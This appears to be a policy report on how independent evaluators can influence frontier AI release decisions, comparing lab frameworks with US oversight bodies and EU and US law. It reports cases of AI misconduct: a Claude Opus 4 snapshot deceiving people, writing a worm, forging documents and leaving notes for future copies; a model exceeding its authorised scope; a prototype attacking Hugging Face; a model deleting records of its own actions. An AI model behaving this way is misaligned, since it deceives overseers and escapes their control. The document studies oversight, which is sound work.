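1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal oversight unit.
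2. The SAG judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. It can ask for more evidence first, including tests by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff report on the safeguards, and the SAG assesses whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. The SAG makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, takes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.
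5. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG receives outside findings as part of its evidence. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". The SAG may also ask independent experts for their opinion, but doesn't have to.

The SAG has little formal power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Because the SAG only advises the chief executive, OpenAI could go ahead even if an evaluator convinced every member.

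An evaluator has more influence over how OpenAI classifies a model. A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development. Suppose OpenAI had rated a model below High for biology, and an evaluator then showed that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI would still judge that evidence itself, but it would have to add safeguards, dispute the evidence or break its own policy.

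OpenAI used these rules for Astra in 2026. In August it said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it paused the work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Planning to have outsiders test the model is a weaker promise than waiting for their approval. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

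OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical capability, and the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An evaluator that wants its objections to count should ask for a clause to that effect in the new version, because OpenAI's current promises to evaluators leave much to the company's discretion.

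It also matters who inside the company can understand an outside finding and press for action on it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders in the main risk areas all report to its head of safety. Either arrangement could work, but evaluators should know which of these people will take their findings to the SAG.

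### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether the risk report is adequate and what to do about training and release. They first receive the report with internal comments and any outside feedback already available. The procedure has no rule for breaking a tie between them.

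They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Normally neither body has to approve it, but both must if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The policy provides for a full external review, in which evaluators read a nearly unredacted report and publish their disagreements with it. Anthropic has to arrange one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition "a very high bar". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

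Anthropic decides whether a model has passed this bar. If METR concluded that AI had doubled the pace of progress and Anthropic disagreed, METR's conclusion would not make a review compulsory. However, the Trust can request a review regardless of the model's capability, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust gained both powers in version 3.2, in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

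The timing of the review further limits its effect on a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after the chief executive and the officer made their decision. The report may also cover models that people are already using, since Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. Even then, they would finish after the executive decision unless Anthropic also moved that decision.

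Anthropic asks reviewers to list their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but its policy does not commit it to replying. However, Anthropic must discuss in each report whether earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable in light of new information, so an evaluator's objection could come up months later.

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to keeping its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, so an evaluator could have argued that going ahead would break that commitment. Anthropic now treats many of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but this isn't a commitment that an evaluator could enforce.

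### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument that the precautions are sufficient. General release can go ahead once the appropriate internal governance body accepts that argument. Outside experts may contribute evidence, but the framework contains no procedure for an evaluator who rejects the safety case.

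| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Where outside findings enter | In the SAG's evidence | In feedback before the decision, or in an external review after it | In the evidence for the safety case |
| Does an objection delay release? | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
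| Must the company answer it in writing? | No | No | No |
| Formal check on the decision | The board can reverse it | The board and the Trust must approve a case based heavily on marginal risk | The governance body must accept the safety case |

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest public example of an evaluator opposing a release is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot of the model for strategic deception, or misleading people to achieve a goal. Its testers gave the model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving its developers or users would help.

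The snapshot deceived people more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some tests it tried to write a self-spreading computer worm, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot internally or publicly.

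Anthropic already knew that the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a user's first message, and it blamed Apollo's results on this fault. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal no matter what, so the fault would have made the results much worse. Anthropic largely fixed it with further training, ran similar tests of its own, and concluded that the final model was about as prone to deception as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It released the model on 22 May. The system card reports no second test by Apollo.

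Before release, Anthropic changed the model that Apollo had objected to, and it published Apollo's advice, which it could have kept private. This is roughly how testing before release should work, except that Anthropic alone diagnosed the fault, fixed it and judged whether the fix had worked. If the further training had taught the model to behave well only in tests like Anthropic's, repeating Apollo's tests would have been more likely to reveal this.

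METR's review of the pilot risk report provided some reassurance about Opus 4, but it came five months after the release and dealt with catastrophic risk. A model can deceive people fairly often without being able to cause a catastrophe. Only a new test of the final model could have shown whether Apollo's objection still applied.

Apollo's advice also applied to use within Anthropic, which a rule about public releases would not cover. Employees may give an internal model access to code and other systems long before customers see it. OpenAI's prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release.

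### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no outside evaluator is known to have asked it to. It shelved the public release, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. An AI agent exceeds its scope if it takes actions or accesses systems that no one has authorised, for instance by searching a company's private files while fixing a bug on its website.

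This decision shows that a developer can give up a planned launch even when no outsider has the power to veto it. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because the decision came soon after the Hugging Face attack and a release that led to a similar attack would have been very hard to defend.

It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats outsiders' objections, because the company's own staff ran the tests, knew how they worked and could repeat them at once. Executives may find it easier to accept bad news from colleagues than from an evaluator who has spent four days with the model. OpenAI could make the comparison possible by publishing how often outside findings have delayed, changed or stopped a release.

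A company can also shelve a public release and keep using the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The company relies on sandboxes to contain models during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them. Evaluators should therefore specify which stages their advice covers, as Apollo did.

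### Should evaluators have a binding veto?

The argument for giving evaluators a veto is that developers find advice easiest to ignore when it matters most. A company that has announced a launch date and fears a competitor will want to believe that a problem is fixed. Its executives suffer some of the harm from a bad release, but the public may suffer most of it. If Apollo had held a veto over Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to convince Apollo, which found the problem, that it was fixed.

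Anthropic favours something similar for the whole industry. It wrote in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It suggested that independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary agreements until governments do. But it won't commit to this alone, because a careful company that paused might let less careful ones set the pace of development.

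That worry is a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. A developer will hardly lose its place in the industry by spending two weeks on training to fix a fault the evaluator objects to. But if the objection is to a basic ability, such as finding unknown security flaws, the delay could last until the whole field has better safeguards, and a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime.

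The more serious problem is that tests are often wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 planned releases would be dangerous, and that an evaluator objects to 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Nobody knows the true rates.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked, out of 50 | Safe models blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator can veto a release | 40 | 190 |
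| An objection leads to a second, independent test, and the release stops if both evaluators object | 32 | 38 |

With a simple veto, only 40 of the 230 blocked models (about 17%) would be dangerous. A second test would reduce the number of safe models blocked by four-fifths, but would let eight more dangerous ones through. If a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, the simple veto might still be the better rule. The calculation assumes that the two evaluators make mistakes independently. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, both evaluators could miss the same danger.

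Giving several evaluators a veto each would make false alarms much more common. OpenAI now has four embedded evaluators. If each objected to 20% of safe models and their mistakes were independent, at least one would object to 59% of safe models (1 − 0.8⁴). The real figure would differ because they study different questions, but a company could easily end up unable to release anything.

A veto would also make it less clear who is responsible for the decision. A developer could treat the absence of a veto as approval, and after an accident it could point out that its evaluator had raised no objection. Its staff might search less carefully for problems they expected someone else to catch. An evaluator that had allowed a model's release would find it hard to investigate impartially what went wrong, because it would be investigating its own decision.

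An evaluator looking for dangers may also give too little weight to a model's benefits. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers break into hospital systems, but it can also help hospitals repair them. If an evaluator would be blamed for an attack but get no credit for the repairs, it has a reason to block too much. Commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

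The Challenger launch suggests how strong the pressure on an evaluator with a veto can be. Thiokol had something close to a veto the evening before the launch, and its managers withdrew their objection to satisfy NASA, their customer. If NASA had been willing to launch against Thiokol's advice, it would have had less reason to get Thiokol to change it.

An AI evaluator with a veto would face the same danger. A blocked launch could hurt a developer far more than an embarrassing paragraph in a system card, so the developer would try harder to change the finding before the evaluator signed it. A developer that chooses its own evaluators could also pick ones that had never blocked a launch. A veto would therefore make the findings less reliable, and they are useful to others even when the developer ignores them.

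A private evaluator chosen by the developer therefore shouldn't have a veto. The argument is different for a regulator with legal power to restrict a model, because the developer can't replace the regulator and courts can review its decisions. Denying private evaluators a veto still leaves room to change the present rules, which let a developer ignore an objection without acknowledging it.

### A temporary hold

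An evaluator could have the power to delay a release for a fixed period, say ten business days, while someone checks its objection. The developer could then go ahead if nobody had found further evidence of danger.

With the invented figures above, 32 of every 230 holds would stop a dangerous release, or about one in seven. If the second test took two weeks, the holds would be worth having as long as a dangerous release did more than about seven times as much harm as a two-week delay. This comparison leaves out the 38 safe models that both evaluators would reject, each of which would set the developer back by much more than two weeks.

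To prevent misuse of holds, an evaluator might get only one per model, and only for an objection that describes a plausible route to severe harm and a test that could settle the matter. With Opus 4, the obvious test would have been for Apollo to repeat its experiments on the final version. If the objection covers wider internal use, the hold should too. Staff should still be able to study the model and fix the problem in a secure environment.

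A developer could avoid holds by not inviting an evaluator. The rule would therefore need a commitment to outside testing of every major model, with enough time to do it. OpenAI's phrase "available and feasible" is too loose for this. With that commitment in place, holds would give developers a reason to bring evaluators in earlier. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and if it could have asked for ten more at the end, OpenAI would have had a reason to start the testing sooner.

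### A duty to answer

Requiring a developer to reply in writing would burden it much less than a hold. Before release, the developer would have to say whether it accepted each serious objection, what it had changed, and why it was going ahead if it disagreed. OpenAI already promises to document the SAG's decisions and to publish its reasons for releasing major models, so adding its answers to evaluators would be a small change.

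A company can write an empty answer, such as "We take these findings seriously and have strengthened our safeguards", which could apply to almost any objection. The rule should therefore require the developer to name the change or evidence that answers the objection. Anthropic's explanation of Apollo's findings was reasonably good by this standard, since it named the fault, criticised the tests for a specific reason and compared the final model with an earlier one. Apollo could have tested that explanation if it had been given the chance.

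Compliance would also be easy to check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer could compare a list of evaluators' objections with the dates of the company's answers, without deciding who was right.

### Approval by the board

Even when a developer answers an objection in writing, the decision stays with executives who may have promised a launch. The developer could require board approval for any release over an evaluator's unresolved objection. Anthropic already requires its board and Trust to approve a case that depends heavily on marginal risk. Extending that rule to serious objections would let the company go ahead, but only after people outside its management had read the evaluator's argument and voted.

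Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, the board can reverse a decision, but a release doesn't have to wait for the board's review. This may be enough for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, since the company can withdraw it. It wouldn't work for gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so approval in advance matters most for releases like this.

Boards can also be a weak check, because directors may meet rarely, know little about AI and rely on the chief executive for information. A board that approved every release within an hour would add little scrutiny. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI is not exercising enough oversight, although the company's restructuring left the nonprofit in charge of this kind of safety decision.

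The evaluator should therefore be able to send its objection directly to the directors and answer their questions without managers in the room. This right would fit naturally under "oversight and dispute resolution", which OpenAI lists among the protocols for its embedded assessments. The directors should also have a deadline, perhaps the end of the ten-day hold, and the release should wait if they miss it. Otherwise a chief executive could go ahead with the release by keeping the objection off the agenda.

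## Who can an evaluator turn to when the sponsor will not act?

If the chief executive and the board both reject an evaluator's objection, the evaluator can publish whatever its agreement allows or drop the matter. Four American arrangements in other fields let evaluators take a disagreement to someone the sponsor doesn't control. The Pentagon's weapons tester and the federal inspectors general can go to Congress. A nuclear safety board can make the Energy Secretary respond publicly. An auditor that loses a client can say publicly whether it agrees with the client's account of their disagreements.

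None of these evaluators can veto the sponsor's final decision. Two of the arrangements have become much weaker since January 2025, although the laws behind them remain in force.

### The Pentagon's test director

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director works for the Secretary of Defense, whose department also buys the weapons, so the position is much like that of an evaluator embedded at an AI developer.

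The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section lets the director take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval and see any department records needed for the job. The director's annual report goes to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. The armed services can comment on the report only in an appendix, and the director can issue it without their comments if they miss the deadline. If the report is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version.

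The director also reports on each major weapon before full production, under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* section. Congress's defence committees must receive this report with "precisely the same content" as the Secretary's copy, plus any comments the Secretary wants to add, so the Secretary can dispute a finding but can't edit it. The department can't decide on full production until the committees have the report, but it can then go ahead even if the report is damning. It can also put a weapon into use earlier, in which case the report follows as soon as practicable.

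The money for the tests comes from the weapon's own budget, which would normally be a reason to doubt them. But testing can't start until the director approves the plan and its projected funding in writing, so the weapon's managers can't quietly order a cheaper test. An AI developer could pay for evaluations on similar terms if the evaluator had to approve the scope and budget before work began.

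### How the test office lost capacity

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's letter, which cites the same review, gives 126 as the starting figure.

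The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They said the cuts made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops. These employees have an interest in a larger office, but the number of posts and the two-month loss of data don't depend on their opinions. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

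The armed services may also be able to avoid the office's oversight by buying weapons through a faster process, the "middle tier of acquisition". In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects, according to GAO figures quoted by Senator Warren's office. Similarly, an AI developer that had promised outside testing only for major releases could avoid it by describing a large change to a model as a minor update.

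On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The director, Amy Henninger, made the decision herself, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American vulnerabilities.

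Hiding these reports now protects little, because adversaries had years to copy them. POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, found that anyone who knew the web addresses could still open the files on 17 August. It argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and the online publication of reports that the department must send to Congress. The Pentagon's concern that harmless details can be revealing when combined is plausible, but it could have left sensitive details out of future reports instead.

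The law protects the director from superiors who want to change a report, but it doesn't ensure that the director will want to publish it. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, as long as Congress receives the reasons.

Congress has tried to reverse some of the damage by requiring the Secretary, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and sent Hegseth 26 questions. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) identifies both as the ranking members of their subcommittees. Ranking members lead the minority party, so the two could set a deadline for answers but had little power to enforce it.

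### Inspectors general and their dismissal

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The U.S. Code requires each of them to report every six months on significant problems in the agency, including any significant management decision with which the inspector general disagrees. It also requires the head of the agency to send the report to the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days of receiving it. The agency still makes the decision, but Congress learns of the disagreement.

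If an agency hasn't finished acting on a recommendation within 12 months, the U.S. Code also requires the inspector general to name the matter in every later report until it does. A similar rule could help with AI disputes that last several releases. For example, METR has complained in more than one review that Anthropic's models may recognise safety tests, but readers have to compare the reviews to see that the issue is still open. A list of unresolved objections, updated every six months, would make this obvious.

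On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. According to AccessWDUN (2025), each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a reason specific to each case, and eight of the 17 sued.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the dismissals had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". If the president had followed the law, they might have lost their jobs a month later anyway. Law&Crime reports that she put the rest of the case on hold, including the question of back pay, until the Supreme Court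 ruled on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The 30-day notice period would still have been useful, because an inspector general could use it to finish a report, warn Congress about an investigation or hand over evidence. But the rule gives little protection if there is no penalty for breaking it and a court takes eight months to rule that it was broken.

### The nuclear safety board

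The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the US Energy Secretary on safety at the country's defence nuclear sites. According to the Board's *Enabling Legislation* (2016), the Secretary both operates and regulates these sites. An AI developer is in a similar position when it both builds a model and judges whether the model is safe.

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* section and the one after it set out how the two sides deal with a recommendation:

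1. The board sends the Secretary a draft with its evidence, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final recommendation and publishes it, along with any related letters from the Secretary.
3. Within 45 days, the Secretary publicly accepts or rejects each part. The board can extend this deadline by up to 45 days.
4. If the Secretary rejects anything, the board either reaffirms its recommendation or revises it.
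5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
6. For each part the Secretary accepts, the department writes a plan within 90 days and normally carries it out within a year.

Steps 3 to 5 require a written answer on the substance of an objection, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't promise their evaluators. The Secretary can reject a recommendation twice, but has to explain the final rejection to the public and to the committees that control the department's budget. The board writes its own recommendations, so the Secretary can comment on them but can't change them.

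The Secretary can sometimes avoid acting on a recommendation or facing public scrutiny over it. After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can still tell the president and Congress that carrying it out is impracticable for budgetary reasons. The duty to publish doesn't cover classified information. The draft stage, which Congress added in 2013, lets the Secretary correct mistakes, but also press for changes before the public knows there is a concern.

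The board also depends on the department for access. In 2019 Congress strengthened the board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", and the Secretary can now refuse only people who lack the right clearance or don't need the information for their work. Twice a year, the board and the Secretary each send Congress a list of the written requests the Secretary refused, and the Secretary adds the reasons. This is a good model for AI, because a developer would find it harder to refuse requests if it had to justify every refusal to someone outside the company.

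Staffing is another weak point. In the 2016 edition of the board's law, the board needed three members for a quorum, and fewer could only hold hearings. Under that rule, a president could have stopped the board from making recommendations by leaving seats empty.

The board's procedure is too slow for most AI releases. If the Secretary used all the time available, a final decision on a rejected recommendation would take at least 105 days, or 150 with an extension. For an imminent or severe threat, the law therefore replaces the procedure with a faster one in which the board writes to both the Secretary and the president, and the president decides.

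An AI version could also set two deadlines for developers, perhaps three working days to answer an objection to a planned release and 45 days to answer a recommendation about their general methods. If METR recommended a better staff survey, for instance, Anthropic would have to accept or reject the recommendation publicly before it relied on another survey.

### When a company changes its auditor

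The fourth arrangement, which covers auditors, is closest to a private AI evaluator's position because a company hires its auditor and can replace it. US securities rules (Item 304 of Regulation S-K and Item 4.01 of Form 8-K) require a company that changes its auditor to disclose recent disagreements with the former one. The former auditor then states whether it agrees with the company's account.

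The company writes its own account of why the auditor left and decides which auditor to hire next, but investors can also read the departing auditor's account. If the company says there were no disagreements and the auditor says there were, investors have good reason to ask more questions. The rule also discourages a company from replacing a strict auditor just before a difficult report, because doing so would draw attention to the dispute.

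The rule can't do much about an auditor that gives in, because an auditor that doesn't object has no disagreement to disclose. It would not have exposed Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron for this reason. A company might also keep an auditor it dislikes and pressure it in other ways. The rule therefore needs to be combined with protections that apply during the engagement.

### What AI evaluators have now

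AI evaluators have only parts of these protections. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts under which developers grant access are rarely public, so some may contain unreported clauses. This table compares the four main protections with the closest publicly known terms.

| Protection | Closest reported term for an AI evaluator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient | OpenAI's board committee on safety and security receives Transluce's full findings on internal models | The committee is part of the developer |
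| Protection from dismissal | Apollo's first assessment lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks | No reported limit on ending either of them early |
| Disclosure when an engagement ends | Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing two of the company's risk reports | No reported duty to explain why a review ended |
| A way to pass on secret evidence | Transluce can give the board committee findings that it can't publish | No reported right to give them to an outside authority |

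OpenAI's dispute resolution protocol could cover some of these gaps. An evaluator negotiating its next agreement could ask OpenAI to name the person who receives unresolved disputes and to set a deadline for a reply.

### A named recipient

Before any dispute arises, the agreement should name the person or office that will receive objections. Otherwise the evaluator has to find someone willing to listen during the dispute, when the developer may argue that the evaluator has no right to speak to that person.

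An evaluator can sensibly turn first to a committee of the developer's board, because its members can question the chief executive and may already be allowed to see company secrets. But they also owe duties to the company, so the evaluator needs someone outside it as well. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full, unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Such a body could also receive evaluators' objections, but it would have power only over auditors.

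Whoever receives an evaluator's objection needs some power over the developer. Congress can cut a weapon's funding or change the law, but when two of its members asked for the test office's staff to be restored, they didn't succeed. An association of evaluators would have even less power. A regulator that could demand documents or delay a release would be much more useful, as long as its staff could understand the objection.

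The recipient should get exactly the text that the chief executive received, as Congress does with the test director's reports. The developer could attach comments, and the release would wait until the recipient confirmed receiving the report. This would stop managers from sending the objection after the launch, but it would not be a veto, since the developer could go ahead the next day.

Developers may worry that evaluators would send every small complaint to a regulator. To limit this, the agreement could cover only objections that concern severe harm and remain after the developer has answered in writing. Evaluators also have a reason to be selective, because a regulator that received 50 trivial complaints would probably not read the next one carefully.

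### Protection from dismissal

A developer can get rid of an evaluator without formally dismissing it, by closing the team's accounts, no longer answering questions or declining to renew the agreement. The Pentagon kept its test office but cut the office's staff and interrupted its access to data. Even a dispute over computer accounts could halt the work of METR's team at Anthropic.

The agreement should therefore list the accounts, computing power and staff contacts that the evaluator needs, and treat the loss of any major item as an early termination. Three things would follow automatically from a termination:

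- The developer gives its reasons in writing to the named recipient.
- The evaluator keeps its access for 30 days so that it can finish its report.
- Its right to publish, subject to the agreed redactions, continues after it leaves.

A paid evaluator would also receive the rest of its fee. An unpaid evaluator such as METR would have to rely on the other terms for protection. Those terms should take effect without a court order, because the inspectors general won their legal argument but didn't get their jobs back.

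A developer sometimes has to remove an evaluator immediately, for example when a team member has leaked a model or passed secrets to a competitor. Giving that person 30 more days of access would be unreasonable. The developer could suspend them at once and let an arbitrator decide within ten days whether the reason was genuine. The rest of the team would keep working in the meantime unless the developer could show they were also involved.

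Government offices also show why it matters who appoints an evaluator's leader. The president appoints the test director, but a developer can't appoint METR's chief executive, which is an advantage of using outside organisations.

### Disclosure when an engagement ends

A developer can currently end an evaluation early without any public sign that the evaluation took place, as the terms of METR's four-company project allowed. Those terms may have encouraged companies to join, but a company with worrying results could have left as easily as one with a scheduling problem.

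An AI version of the auditor rule would require a short public notice whenever an engagement ended early, or ended on time without the planned report. The developer would state the reason and list any unresolved disagreements. The evaluator would then publish its own statement, which the developer could not edit.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the model that deleted records of its own actions, the developer then ended the work and announced that the project had "concluded as priorities changed". The evaluator could reply, "We disagree. We had an unresolved objection about the monitoring of an internal model, and we had not finished our report." Customers and regulators would then know what to ask about, without learning how the model deleted the records or how the monitoring works.

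The contract should list the kinds of disagreement that the evaluator may disclose, such as those over access, method, safeguards or the wording of a conclusion. Otherwise the developer could argue that even the existence of a disagreement was confidential. The evaluator should also be free to disclose that it has resigned, because a developer might make the work impossible and wait for the team to leave.

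This right would give evaluators some leverage, which they could misuse, for example by threatening a damaging exit statement in a dispute over payment. The developer's own notice would limit the harm, and so would the requirement that the evaluator name a specific objection it had already made in writing. An evaluator that complained publicly about every client would also struggle to find new clients.

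The greater danger is that evaluators would rarely use the right, for the same reason. METR and Redwood felt this pressure when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. A mandatory statement would reduce the pressure, because an evaluator that had to answer "agree" or "disagree" after every early ending would not be singling out one developer. Most readers could ignore the notices about routine endings.

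### Passing on secret evidence

An outside recipient can't do much with a conclusion unless it is allowed to see the evidence. Suppose the developer uses the model in the example only internally. The evaluator may be unable to publish anything about it, and a regulator that heard only of "concerns about monitoring" couldn't tell whether to act.

The simplest solution is to write two versions of the report. The full one would go to a few named people at the regulator, who could read it in a secure room without taking copies. The evaluator would leave the secrets out of the public version but note in it that a fuller one exists and who has it. The test director has to send Congress classified and unclassified versions at the same time. The same timing matters here, because a public version that arrives six months later is of little use to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

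Every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, and a government office may be a more attractive target for spies than an evaluator. That risk is a reason to keep the list of readers short and leave out material that doesn't affect the finding, such as the exact design of a model. But the developer already trusts the evaluator's staff with the same evidence, so the risk doesn't justify keeping the whole report inside the company.

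The developer also shouldn't have the final say on what counts as secret. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information", The Straits Times reported. It was the first time in more than 20 years that the public had not received that report. An AI developer could use the label "trade secret" in the same way. If the recipient could read the full text and order the release of passages that contained no real secret, the developer would have to justify each redaction to the recipient.

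## What does the law require, and how independent are governments' own evaluators?

Most current laws leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028, but the audited company will hire the auditor. California will certify evaluators but won't require anyone to use them. Only the European Union has given a public authority the power to pick an evaluator, demand access to a model and then act against that model.

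The British and American governments also test models themselves. Their evaluators need permission from developers but not funding from them, and they answer to politicians who may want the AI industry to grow.

| Instrument | Status | Who picks the evaluator | If the developer rejects the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The developer | No set procedure, but the EU's AI Office can investigate |
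| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The European Commission | The Commission can restrict the model, and the developer can go to court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer | The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer, if it wants to be verified | Verification is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Whoever commissions the audit | No procedure reported |
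| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | No audit required | Does not arise |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Depends on the final text |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, not enforceable | Not specified | Not specified |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with building biological weapons. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the regulator that it complies with the Act in some other way.

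Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers promise to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

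The developer decides whether an exception applies, but has to justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The exception for a failed search for an evaluator is probably easier to abuse. Only two or three organisations can test for some dangers, so a developer that offered little access or a low fee might well find none.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, suitable information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. These criteria don't cover shares, other contracts or job offers. The word "independent" may exclude evaluators with the worst conflicts of interest, but it doesn't clearly exclude a firm like Accenture, which also helps sell Anthropic's products.

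Developers must give the AI Office a report on the model around the time of its release. They attach the evaluators' own reports if these are available and confidentiality agreements allow it, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A confidentiality clause as broad as the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts could therefore keep the full findings from the regulator as well as the public.

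The Code has no procedure for settling a disagreement between a developer and its evaluator. Under the Code, developers do promise to give some outside testers free access to models after release, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against outsiders who test responsibly and publish what they find.

### When the Commission does the testing

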